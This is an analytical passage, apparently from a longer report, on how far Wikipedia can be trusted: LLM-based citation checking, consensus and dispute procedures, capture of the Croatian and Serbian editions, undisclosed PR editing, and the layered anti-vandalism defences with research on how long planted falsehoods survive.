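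A fairly small model may be enough to judge whether a source supports a claim. The Foundation's researcher tried gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 37 citations and found it good at recognising unsupported claims but too strict with supported ones. For instance, it flagged that a source did not confirm that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American, an omission most editors would let pass.

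In a larger comparison, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources. Many of the claims contained planted errors. One, for example, described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. A good checker should judge that the textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim. The study scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model passes most of the good citations and few of the bad ones (1 is perfect). On factual support, scores ran from 0.65 to 0.75 and the differences between models were within the margin of error, so expensive models were not clearly better than cheap ones. Even among models with similar scores, some passed too many bad citations and others rejected too many good ones.

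Even experts don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim. For *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which applies automated checking to academic papers, three specialists in information science labelled 1,444 citations. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had already refined their guidelines over several rounds, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably because some citations are hard to classify.

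### Checking citations whoever wrote the text

A tool that checks claims against their cited sources needs only the claim and the source, so it can treat human and machine-written text alike. Unlike a detector of AI-written text, it would flag a person's misreading of a book and pass a chatbot's sentence that the source supports.

How useful the checker is depends on how common bad citations are where someone uses it. Alaexis's tool catches about 70% of citations that don't support their claim and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of the good ones. If a share *b* of the citations is bad, the tool catches a share *s* of those, and it raises a false alarm on a share *a* of the good ones, then the share of its flags that are correct is

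$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)a}$$

The table applies this formula to 1,000 citations, with *s* at 70% and *a* at 15%. The first two rows use Alaexis's range for Wikipedia in general, and the third uses the share of unsupported claims in the Foundation's small sample from newcomers. The last row is a guess at what an article like those in Wiki Education's study might contain.

| Share of citations that are bad | Bad citations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
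|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| 5% | 35 | 143 | 20% |
| 25% | 175 | 113 | 61% |
| 80% | 560 | 30 | 95% |

Across ordinary articles, at least four in five flags could be false, though the share may be lower because 15% is an upper limit. An editor would have to open every flagged source to find the bad citations, and the tool would still miss 30% of them. The tool is far more useful on newcomers' additions or on articles that already look suspicious. Wiki Education in effect works this way, using a detector to choose which text a person should check against its sources.

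Software could handle the volume of new citations. In December 2025, editors using the visual editor on English Wikipedia made 78,460 edits that added a citation. If the software could evaluate half of them, it would need to check about one a minute. Foundation staff are considering whether to show the results to newcomers as they write or only to the editors who review changes. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider the reference popup as an entry point to a reference verification check* proposes letting readers request a check from the footnote itself. By spring 2026, Alaexis's tool had only 14 active users.

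The half that software can't evaluate includes many books and paywalled articles, which are often the best sources on a subject. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors should not reject a source because it is difficult or costly to obtain. Wunsch has noticed that chatbots tend to use free web pages over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. If Wikipedia treated a passed software check as a mark of quality, human editors would have a reason to favor free web pages too.

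## Editorial authority: who decides what stands, and how a group can take control

A footnote can show that a published source supports a claim, but someone still has to decide whether the claim belongs in the article, how much space it gets, and what to do when two good sources conflict. Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief, so volunteers settle these questions among themselves, and anyone who uses the encyclopedia to train, test or oversee AI accepts their decisions.

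### How a dispute runs

Suppose an article states that a dam displaced 12,000 people and cites a government report. An editor changes the number to 40,000 and cites a university study. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit has presumed consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. If nobody objects, the new number stays, even if nobody else has read it.

In this case a second editor reverts the change. The first could put it back, but an administrator can block both editors for repeated reverting, which Wikipedians call "edit warring", no matter who is right about the dam. The policy recommends trying a compromise, such as giving both numbers and naming the source of each.

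If that fails, the two editors argue on the article's discussion page, or talk page. They should rely on sources and policy, and "I just don't like it" usually doesn't count as an argument. Because only two people disagree, they can ask a third for a non-binding opinion. They can also open a request for comment, a neutrally worded question that appears on central lists so that editors with no stake in the dam can join in.

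These discussions often last about a month. An editor who took no part then reads the arguments and writes up the outcome, which Wikipedians call closing the discussion. Ten editors who simply trust the government can lose to three who show that its report counted only landowners. Sockpuppets (extra accounts that one person runs) and people recruited for their opinions (a practice called canvassing) get little or no weight.

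Many discussions end without agreement. The article then usually goes back to the version from before the dispute, so the earlier figure of 12,000 would stay. If the disputed material is about a living person, editors often remove it instead. A reader who sees only the article can't tell whether editors agreed on a number or failed to agree on replacing it. Anyone can reopen the question later with new evidence. However, a few editors on one page can't override a policy that the wider community has accepted.

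Administrators can decide whether an edit breaks a policy, but they don't rule on how many people the dam displaced. The Arbitration Committee doesn't either. This panel of volunteers, elected by other editors, hears the English edition's hardest disputes to resolve, and had 15 members in October 2025. It can ban people from a topic or from the whole site, and its decisions override consensus. But its members are not subject experts, and they rule on conduct rather than content, so they could ban the editor who kept inserting 40,000 and still leave the number in the article.

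### Where the Foundation can step in

The Wikimedia Foundation has legal control of the site. Its decisions override consensus, and editors may not reverse its formal interventions without permission. It has used this power sparingly. From 2012 to September 2021 it banned 93 users, including seven prominent mainland Chinese editors in the final month, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021).

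Volunteers can sometimes overrule the Foundation in everyday matters. In June 2025 the Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles on the mobile site. Dozens of editors objected. One argued that human editors' individual faults even out because others correct them, while the summaries would put a single unreliable author at the top of the page and give everyone else no control over the text. The Foundation paused the experiment after what 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* describes as an "overwhelmingly negative reaction". Ukrainska Pravda's *Wikipedia abandons AI article summarization due to editors' protest* reports that the trial was halted within two days of the 2 June announcement.

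Accounts differ on whether any readers saw the AI summaries. Whitwam (2025) wrote in *"Yuck": Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt* that testing had begun, while Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) described the test as a proposed trial in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*.

The editors had no formal right to stop it, because the consensus policy allows developers and Foundation staff to make decisions about software features without the English edition's approval. But the Foundation could not easily replace the people who write the articles, so their objections were hard to ignore.

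### What capture is

Capture is control of an article, a topic or a whole edition by a group that makes it serve the group's own ends. An article can be biased without being captured, because the available sources lean one way or because most of the volunteers who care about the subject have similar opinions. Ordinary disagreement isn't capture as long as either side can lose the argument. Vandals damage pages, often crudely, but a group that has captured a page wants its text to last, so it has reason to write soberly and add footnotes.

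Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, take the idea of capture from political economy. Researchers in that field distinguish ordinary corruption, in which someone distorts how existing rules are applied, from state capture, in which a group shapes the rules themselves. On Wikipedia, the difference determines whether anyone can still use the dispute procedure to correct a slanted article.

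### Croatian Wikipedia

A small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. Kharazian and colleagues used 15 interviews with Croatian and Serbian editors and people who work across editions to reconstruct how the group did it.

The edition's founders had become much less active by about 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. One of them was for a time practically the only active "bureaucrat", the role that can appoint administrators. The group gave powers to its friends, agreed on positions in private Discord and Telegram chats, and then presented them on the site as settled. It used sockpuppets to win administrator elections. It also chose two "checkusers", who can see the IP addresses behind accounts and are supposed to catch sockpuppets, and one of these checkusers later fabricated evidence.

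Critics inside the edition had little protection because it had no written procedure for removing an administrator and no policy on when administrators could block people. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor's work on LGBT topics was repeatedly removed for supposed faults of language or style.

The effect on content was serious, as the article on Jasenovac shows. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' much lower victim counts the same weight as historians' estimates.

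*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) recounts that editors had complained since about 2007. A request for comment was opened in 2013 on Meta, the site where editors from different editions discuss shared business. The group's leader was not banned from all Wikimedia sites until November 2020, after another request for comment. By then volunteers had removed many of the other administrators. The following June, the Foundation published an outside expert's report, which found that the request-for-comment system had evidently failed. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand" some of the risks.

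Kharazian and colleagues asked why the Serbian edition, similar in age and an equally attractive target for nationalists, had largely escaped a takeover. One of its founders had made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This brought in people with different politics, and one editor recalled a roughly even split between liberals and right-wingers. The edition also had written rules for removing administrators, and only accounts at least three months old could vote in administrator elections, which made sockpuppets harder to use. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two editions.

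On 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six administrators and highly active editors of Serbian Wikipedia. It gave no public reasons, but Bluerasberry and colleagues think a controversy over nationalist bias probably influenced the decision. An experienced Serbian editor told them that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not appear to act as a group. Another user told the magazine Vreme that the bans were a huge success for freedom of knowledge. Outsiders can't tell whether openness and written rules eventually failed to protect Serbian Wikipedia or the Foundation removed much of the edition's leadership without justification.

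### Paid editing by a public relations firm

Taking control of a single article is much easier. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported that the London firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to change clients' Wikipedia pages without disclosing it, which breaks the site's terms. The alleged edits date from 2016 to 2024, and a contractor called Web3 Consulting made many of the earlier ones, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*. Portland denied the allegations. According to Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry*, the subcontractors allegedly buried references to critical reporting for the state of Qatar before the 2022 World Cup.

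One of the pages was about AGRA, an African farming programme that the Gates Foundation helps fund. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* reports that in 2020 and 2021, accounts linked to Web3 Consulting deleted a section summarising evaluations of the programme. The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026) says editors reverted the page after the Bureau's report. The section had apparently been missing for at least four years. Both publications are critical of AGRA, but anyone can check the edits in the page history.

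Alberto Fittarelli is a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital threats. In the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he explains that such changes last because people hardly notice small edits, though they easily spot blatant ones, and because the information is hard to take back once it has spread.

An account on X later used the investigation to argue that Wikipedia was "corrupt to its core", and Elon Musk, whose company runs a rival encyclopedia, reposted it with approval. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism called this a complete distortion. In *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, its editor-in-chief explained that the reporting had shown how difficult undisclosed paid editing is.

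Both sides are partly right, because an edit that fails on a closely watched page may survive on an obscure one. Nobody knows the overall success rate, because the most successful edits have not been found. Still, these contractors did not control the rules or the administrators. Once someone noticed the AGRA edits, an ordinary revert undid them, whereas on the Croatian edition an editor who reverted might have been blocked.

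### The neutrality dispute on English Wikipedia

The English edition's coverage of Israel and Gaza is harder to judge, because the two sides disagree about what a neutral article would look like. One article's title changed from "Allegations of genocide" to "Gaza genocide". According to The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* (2025), critics thought the new title prejudged an open legal and historical question, while defenders cited the weight of support among scholars and non-governmental organisations. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, called the article "particularly egregious". Twenty-three members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Foundation about antisemitic content, citing the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism.

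*Wikipedia Bans Leader of Pro-Hamas Edit Gang* (2026), a Pirate Wires story, accuses one editor of coordinating over a million pro-Hamas edits. It reports that the Arbitration Committee voted unanimously in January 2026 to ban the editor from Wikipedia, and that the ban took effect in March after procedural challenges.

The ban is better evidence than the number of edits, because Wikipedia's editors elected the committee that imposed it. But the committee judges conduct, so the ban does not show that any particular article is wrong. A million edits could also include many minor corrections, such as punctuation fixes. To show distortion, a critic would need to sample the edits and count how many changed a passage's meaning in a way that went against the balance of the sources.

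ADL's *Damage Done*, from October 2026, makes the stronger complaint that the work of banned editors remains unreviewed. This can easily happen when the committee bans editors but leaves others to review their text. Defenders can reply that text should be judged by its sources, whoever wrote it, and that any editor can correct it. But someone still has to check it, and at one minute per edit, a million edits would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

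Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, argues in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* (2026) that the people who close discussions often take sides and pick winners, when they should help to document the disagreement. He adds that the guideline on closing discussions never mentions compromise. The consensus policy does ask editors to adapt a proposal to win over dissenters, but that doesn't show how often they succeed. Recording every view is also risky, and the Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac treated deniers as one side of a debate. Someone has to decide how much weight each view deserves, and Sanger's criticism is strongest where the sources really are divided.

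In June 2026 the English edition's editors banned Sanger for canvassing. He had asked his followers to help change Wikipedia's rules through a proposed project on intellectual diversity. The draft project broke no rule, but the recruiting did, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). Sanger denies canvassing. He says the community banned him for promoting an initiative to protect "currently disfavoured views and groups", including pro-Israel views (Bandler, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, 2026).

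A discussion about a ban should stay open for at least 72 hours, but someone banned Sanger sooner. Administrators lifted the ban and reimposed it once the time was up, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for Canvassing*. In a comment in The Signpost (2026), one editor said that an indefinite block on Sanger that month had been improper. On the Croatian edition, nobody could have forced such a correction. But a fair procedure doesn't solve the problem that the people who judged Sanger belonged to the community whose neutrality he was questioning.

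Wikipedia could be biased even if no group has taken control of it. If editors' ratings of sources lean one way, thousands of articles can lean the same way without anyone conspiring or breaking a rule. Complaints about neutrality include the New York Post's call for technology companies to cut ties with Wikipedia until it cited sources like the Post. Editors can reply that the ratings reflect each publication's record of fact-checking and that the discussions are public. Comparing the error rates of accepted and excluded outlets on the same events would be a better test than either side's grievances.

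Outside pressure could also become a form of capture, for example if editors who fear exposure leave a topic to people who don't. The Wikipedian reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested in a leaked fundraising appeal that it would unmask anonymous editors, and that a US attorney hinted at reviewing the Wikimedia Foundation's tax status.

### Whether open process is enough

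The usual argument for trusting Wikipedia is that its decisions are public, anyone can contest them, and editors with opposing views check one another. In its transparency report for the second half of 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation describes the moderation of each article as completely transparent and visible on the talk page.

On the Croatian edition, page histories were public throughout, but the group made its decisions in private chats. The history of the AGRA page showed which account had deleted the section, but not who was paying. The Foundation's reasons for the Serbian bans are not public. A public record still helps people work out later what happened, but in the Croatian case it did not lead to a quick correction, partly because most outsiders could not read the language.

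The right to contest a decision also matters only if people are able and willing to use it. On Croatian Wikipedia, administrators blocked many of those who tried. Anyone could have restored the deleted section about AGRA, but apparently nobody did until journalists drew attention to the deletion.

The best evidence for open process comes from *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, a study by Shi and colleagues that Kharazian and colleagues cite. It found that politically mixed teams produced better articles on politics, social issues and science than teams of like-minded editors. This is probably because the mixed teams argued longer and had to take more points of view into account. The finding fits the contrast between the Serbian and Croatian editions up to 2020. But an obscure page may have no opposing editors, and on a famous page the larger or more persistent side can still win. The title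 of the Gaza article is still in dispute despite plenty of scrutiny.

### How an outside user could notice capture

A general accuracy check would probably miss a group's takeover of an edition. Kharazian and colleagues count 213,000 articles in the Croatian edition. If a group had slanted 1% of them, a random sample of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no slanted articles. Even a larger sample would show only a small rise in the average error rate, because the slanted articles would be concentrated in a few subjects.

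It may be more useful to measure who holds power. Suppose *s<sub>i</sub>* is administrator *i*'s share of all the blocks in a year. The effective number of administrators making those decisions is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If ten administrators each make a tenth of the blocks, *N* is 10. If one makes 82% and the other nine make 2% each, *N* is about 1.5, although the edition still lists ten administrators. The formula also works for appointments or edits to a single topic. It can't detect a group of ten friends who share the work equally, so a user would also need to check whom the administrators block and what they delete.

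| What to measure | Possible sign of capture | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes blocks and appointments | A few people make nearly all of them | The edition is small |
| Rules for removing administrators | None exist, or nobody has ever used them | The edition is young |
| Blocks of established editors | Many follow criticism of an administrator | The critics also broke rules |
| Reverts of newcomers, by topic | Far more on national history than on, say, botany | The topic attracts more bad edits |
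| Deletions of sourced criticism | Accounts with few other interests make them without discussion | The sources were poor |
| The same claim in other editions | One edition differs from all the others | The others copied one another |

In a rough comparison using figures from Bluerasberry and colleagues, the Serbian edition had 10 active administrators for about 704,000 articles in spring 2026, or one for every 70,000. The English edition had 411, a record low, for more than seven million articles, or about one for every 17,000. When an edition has fewer administrators, fewer people would have to cooperate to capture it, though a low number doesn't prove that this has happened.

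Comparing Wikipedia's language editions would have flagged the Croatian article on Jasenovac, and translation software now makes such comparisons easy. But editions often disagree. Kharazian and colleagues describe a study by Rogers of articles about the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which the English, Dutch, Serbian, Croatian and Serbo-Croatian editions each gave a distinct account. A difference between editions can be a reason to check the underlying sources, but the account most editions share isn't necessarily right.

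These signs need testing before anyone relies on them. The Croatian and Serbian editions between 2011 and 2020 would be a good place to start, because much of the record is public and researchers already know which one a small group controlled.

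## Vandalism: deliberate damage and the layers that remove it

The administrators who controlled Croatian Wikipedia used blocks and reverts to silence critics, but editors mostly use these tools against vandalism, meaning edits intended to damage an article. Under the site's policy, which volunteers quote in Wikipedia's *Avoid the word "vandal"*, "any good-faith effort to improve the encyclopedia is not vandalism", even a misguided one. A student who enters the wrong population for a town has committed vandalism if they invented the number for fun, but not if they misread a table.

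A hoax is a falsehood that its author wants people to believe. It counts as vandalism but is harder to spot than a page full of insults. Wikipedia's *Obvious vandalism* lists plausible-sounding hoaxes among the less obvious kinds, along with small changes to figures such as a person's height or a sports statistic. Promotion, including undisclosed paid editing, is a separate problem with its own rules.

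Researchers can't tell an editor's intent from a page history, so they have to measure vandalism indirectly. One working definition at the Wikimedia Foundation counts edits by anonymous users, or by accounts with fewer than 25 edits, that someone else reverts within 24 hours. This includes rejected edits by newcomers who meant well and misses any deliberate falsehood that lasted longer than a day.

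Two imaginary edits to the article on the Danube show how Wikipedia's defences work. One replaces the opening paragraph with swear words, and the other changes the river's length from 2,850 to 2,580 kilometres.

### Edit filters

An edit filter is a rule that Wikipedia's software applies to an edit before publishing it. If the edit matches a pattern, the filter can log it, tag it for others to look at, warn the editor or block the edit. The English edition has had filters since 2009. When a filter blocks an edit, the editor sees a message and can report a false positive, according to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on the system. The notes count 155 users who can manage filters on the English edition.

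Filters suit damage that recurs in the same form. The Wikimedia Foundation's 2025 research plan, *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, calls them quite coarse. A filter could easily stop swear words, but a vandal's change to a river's length looks like thousands of legitimate corrections. Some newer filters look for signs of machine-written text.

The software can also prompt people before they publish. Reference Check, for example, asks editors who add new material to cite a source. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* found that users who saw the prompt in a 2024 trial were 2.2 times as likely to publish an addition that had a reference and wasn't reverted within 48 hours. The revert rate for new content fell by 8.6%. The prompt mostly helps people who didn't know they needed a source, and a vandal can ignore it.

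### ClueBot NG

If the first edit gets past the filters, the next defence on the English edition is ClueBot NG, a program that two volunteers created in 2010. It scores new edits, reverts the worst within seconds and leaves each editor a message.

ClueBot NG learned from past edits that people had labelled as vandalism or constructive. One part of the program compares how often each word occurs in the two groups, so a swear word, which is more common in vandalism, raises the estimated probability of vandalism. A neural network combines this estimate with other measurements, such as the share of capital letters, into a single score. Training adjusted the network so that its scores separated the two groups as well as possible.

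The operators then have to choose the score at which the bot reverts an edit. They start from the share of good edits they are willing to lose, *α*, and take the lowest threshold that respects it:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : P(\text{score} \ge t \mid \text{good edit}) \le \alpha\,\}$$

They fix the false positives first because those mistakes can do more harm. A person may still catch a bad edit that the bot misses, but when the bot reverts a newcomer's good edit, the newcomer gets a warning from a machine and may not come back.

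During a trial in November 2010, the accepted false-positive rate was 0.25% of good edits. One of the bot's developers wrote in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that people generally considered this acceptable in exchange for removing over half of all vandalism, and that most of the good edits it reverted were poor in some way. The operators later lowered the rate to 0.1%, at which they say the bot catches about 40% of vandalism. The table applies both rates to 100,000 edits, assuming 5,000 are vandalism.

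| Accepted false-positive rate | Good edits reverted | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 238 | at least 2,500 | at most 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

With the stricter setting, the bot would wrongly revert 143 fewer good edits but miss at least 500 more bad ones. About 4.5% of its reverts (95 of 2,095) would still be wrong, because good edits are much more common than vandalism.

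The bot also leaves some high-scoring edits alone. Its logs for two days in August 2023 contain 363 edits that it flagged, and it reverted 273 of them. Another user had reverted 28 first. In most of the other cases, the bot had made an earlier revert or the editor had a sufficient record of edits. These figures come from the maintainer's replies in Samwalton9-WMF's *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (2023), an enquiry on the Foundation's public planning site.

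The enquiry began because the bot was reverting far fewer edits than it used to. From 2010 to early 2013 it averaged 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day. By 2019 the rate had fallen to 150 to 250 a day. It partly recovered, then fell to 65 in August 2022, and was back to 150 to 200 in the ten months to June 2023. People now make about 4.5 million edits a month to the English edition, so at the 2023 rate the bot would revert slightly more than one edit in a thousand.

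Nobody established why the bot was making fewer reverts. The maintainer said that, as far as he knew, nobody had retrained the model or changed its thresholds since its approval. Edit filters and page protection may be stopping more vandalism before it reaches the bot, or editors may be behaving better. Vandalism may also have changed, so that a model trained on edits from 2010 no longer detects it. The bot may also have run short of computing power after a move to new servers in March 2022, since its components had restarted 17,751 times in 96 days, or about once every eight minutes. Over the whole period, the share of its reverts that somebody undid fell from about 16% to 8%, so its reverts do not seem to have become less accurate.

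### Scores of how likely an edit is to be reverted

ClueBot NG works only on the English edition. The Wikimedia Foundation has built more general models, beginning with a service called ORES, which estimated the probability that each edit was damaging. People could use the scores to decide which edits to check first.

A patroller needs a lower threshold than a bot. In an example for English Wikipedia from the Wikimedia Foundation's *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, an editor who reads only edits scoring at least 0.148 can skip 74.3% of all edits and still see 90.8% of the damaging ones. Out of 1,000 edits, 50 of them damaging, the editor would read 257 and find about 45 of the damaging ones. That threshold is too low for a bot, which would revert more than 200 good edits, whereas a patroller would only spend time reading them.

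*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to ORES that covers 47 languages. The new system was more accurate and less biased against certain groups of contributors. Models of this kind estimate revert risk, the probability that other editors will undo an edit.

Reverts are convenient training labels because page histories already contain millions of them, so no one has to judge each edit again. But they mark only the damage that patrollers noticed. If someone changes the length of the Danube and nobody objects, the edit is labeled as good, and a model trained on many such cases will rate the next one as unlikely to be vandalism. Adding more edits labeled the same way won't fix this.

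The Wikimedia Foundation's Automoderator reverts any edit that scores above a threshold each community sets. The Turkish edition chose about 0.985. The Foundation developed the tool partly because few editions had their own bot. A Foundation list includes nine, which rely on volunteers to keep their bots running. When staff began comparing these bots with Automoderator in early 2026, they learned that the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025 and that the Portuguese one appeared to have stopped in 2020.

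The first results, in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, cover 4,508 edits to the Simple English Wikipedia between 25 and 31 January 2026. Judging by the reported percentages, the local bot reverted about 32 of them. With a threshold of 0.87, Automoderator would have reverted about 582, including 28 of the 32 that the bot reverted.

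Everybody on the site together reverted 509 edits that week, so Automoderator would have undone at least 73 edits that the community left alone, or one in eight of its reverts. The Foundation had hoped for about one in a hundred. Staff concluded that the threshold, which they had estimated from the Indonesian edition, was probably wrong for Simple English. Some of the 73 may have been vandalism that people had missed, but the staff member who requested the comparison doubted that editors there were missing many bad edits.

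Other users also undid 6.2% of the local bot's reverts, or about two of only 32. English Wikipedia, the edition that matters most for the uses described earlier, had no result yet.

### Patrollers and watchlists

People check the edits that the programs leave in place. Some follow a live list of recent changes, often with software that puts the riskiest edits at the top and lets them revert with one click. Others keep a watchlist, a personal list of pages whose changes they want to see. A patroller going through recent changes might look at the Danube edit for a few seconds and find the unexplained new number suspicious. Someone who watches the article because they know about rivers is much more likely to recognise that 2,580 is wrong.

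This protection is uneven. A famous article may have hundreds of watchers, while an article on a minor tributary may have none who are still active. The Foundation tried to find such gaps in 2025 by recording what happened to every edit on several large editions in a given month. It classed an edit as unreviewed if, among other things, nobody had reverted it, marked it as checked or edited over it, and the author's edits didn't automatically count as checked.

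On the Swedish edition, 68% of edits from October 2024 were still unreviewed, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *[WE1.5.3] Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement*. Someone may have read many of them and seen nothing to fix. Software also tended to give them low revert-risk scores, but a plausible false number would get a low score too. On the German and Polish editions, a noticeable share of the unreviewed edits had elevated scores.

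### Protection, review before publication and blocks

If vandals keep returning to a page, an administrator can protect it. On the English edition, only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits can change a semi-protected page. A stronger level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and only administrators can edit a fully protected page. In 2006 the comedian Stephen Colbert encouraged his television audience to vandalise the article on elephants, and administrators protected many elephant-related pages. Protection also keeps out newcomers with something useful to add, so administrators don't apply it everywhere.

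The German edition's review of newcomers' edits is less drastic, because anyone can still propose a change. Most readers would never see the swear words, but the review might not stop the changed length, since reviewers only have to confirm that an edit contains no obvious vandalism and don't have to check every fact.

Administrators can also block the person responsible, usually after up to four warnings, the first of which assumes that the person meant well. Ryan McGrady studied more than 20 million entries in the English edition's block log from 2004 to 2024. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) reports that most of them come from a sharp rise since 2020 in automatic blocks on open proxies, servers that hide a user's real address. McGrady explains in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers*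 that bots block these servers before anyone has misused them.

After excluding the proxies, McGrady found that blocks had become longer and the stated reasons vaguer, with more use of words like "disruption". McGrady interprets this as a shrinking group of volunteers giving up some openness to save work. The total number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of the amount of vandalism.

### How long damage lasts

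In the first half of 2011, the bot ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these failures as a natural experiment, comparing how quickly bad edits were reverted with and without the bot. Reverts took almost twice as long while it was down. Editors still reverted the damage eventually, so the bot mainly made the process faster.

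That result comes from a time when ClueBot NG made about ten times as many reverts a day as it did in 2023, so an outage today might have a smaller effect. The study also includes only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so it can't show how long damage lasts if nobody recognises it.

To find that out, a researcher has to know which claims are false, and the simplest way is to plant them. Alexander Halavais, an American professor, added subtle errors to Wikipedia, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years. Volunteers removed every error within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). But patrollers who find one bad edit often check the user's other edits, so finding one planted error can lead them to the rest.

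The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to reduce this effect in November and December 2007 by spreading out the false claims he inserted about well-known and less well-known philosophers. The raw data in his *Fibs in the Wikipedia* list 36 claims. Editors removed 15, marked three as needing a citation and left 18 alone.

Editors dealt with 16 of the 36 claims within nine hours, but with only two of the remaining 20. They removed one after 21 hours and flagged the other after 45. This is consistent with patrollers looking at new edits once and then moving on to newer ones.

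Some of the catches were not independent, despite the precautions. One vandal patroller removed the claims about Carl Hempel, Michel de Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas, all within 44 minutes. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) estimates that this kind of patrol accounted for 20% to 25% of the catches. A vandal who made only one such edit might have had a better chance of escaping detection than the totals suggest.

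The style of a false claim probably also affected whether editors caught it. An editor took two minutes to delete a story that a wild dog had mauled Kierkegaard as a boy. Nobody changed the false claim that Leibniz wrote many manuscripts in a shorthand based on binary numbers, which sounds like something he might have done. A false claim that Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol lasted 52 hours, until a different vandal added sexual nonsense to the article. The editor who came to remove the nonsense noticed the wrestling claim and asked for a citation.

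Magnus repeated the test about fifteen years later. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) reports "surprisingly similar results", even though both the site and its community had changed. Both experiments were small and used only claims about philosophers, so the figure of one half shouldn't be applied to all false claims. They are still better evidence on subtle damage than any count of reverts, because Magnus knew which false claims editors had missed.

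Editors tend to remove whole articles about invented subjects faster, partly because volunteers check new pages separately. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) covers more than 20,000 articles that editors had identified as hoaxes. Editors caught about 92% within a day, but roughly one in a hundred lasted more than a year. People shown a hoax beside a genuine article picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used evidence such as the article's links with the rest of Wikipedia and its creator's record got 86%. The study could include only hoaxes that somebody had found, so the true share that lasted more than a year may be higher.

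One of the best-known hoaxes to escape early removal is the article on Alan MacMasters, the supposed inventor of the electric toaster, which fooled readers for years before someone exposed it. Inverse mentions other hoaxes, including volumes of false Russian history that one user wrote on Chinese Wikipedia.

### What stays on the page

Crude vandalism makes up most of what the defences handle, but it may be only a small part of what a reader finds at any given moment. If *λ* bad edits arrive each day and each one lasts *W* days on average, the number present at any time is

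$$L = \lambda W$$

Suppose that 2,000 crude edits a day get through the filters and each lasts five minutes. About seven are then visible at once. If people also add ten plausible falsehoods a day, and each lasts a year, the encyclopedia contains 3,650 of them. These numbers are invented, but plausible falsehoods would outnumber visible crude edits for a wide range of values. Doubling the time crude edits last, as happened when ClueBot NG was offline, would raise the number visible only from seven to fourteen.

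This somewhat overstates the problem for human readers, because long-lived falsehoods tend to sit on pages that few people open. Low readership offers less protection when a developer trains a model on every article, or when a test deliberately includes obscure people, as FActScore did. Even short-lived damage can persist in a copy made before editors remove it.

Errors that don't come from vandalism can take years to repair when nothing on the page looks wrong. When a journal retracts a scientific paper, the Wikipedia articles that cite it don't change, so no new edit appears on the list of recent changes and patrollers have nothing to react to. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives the median time to correct such a citation as 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days, or more than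 seven years, in the life sciences.

### When fluent prose costs nothing

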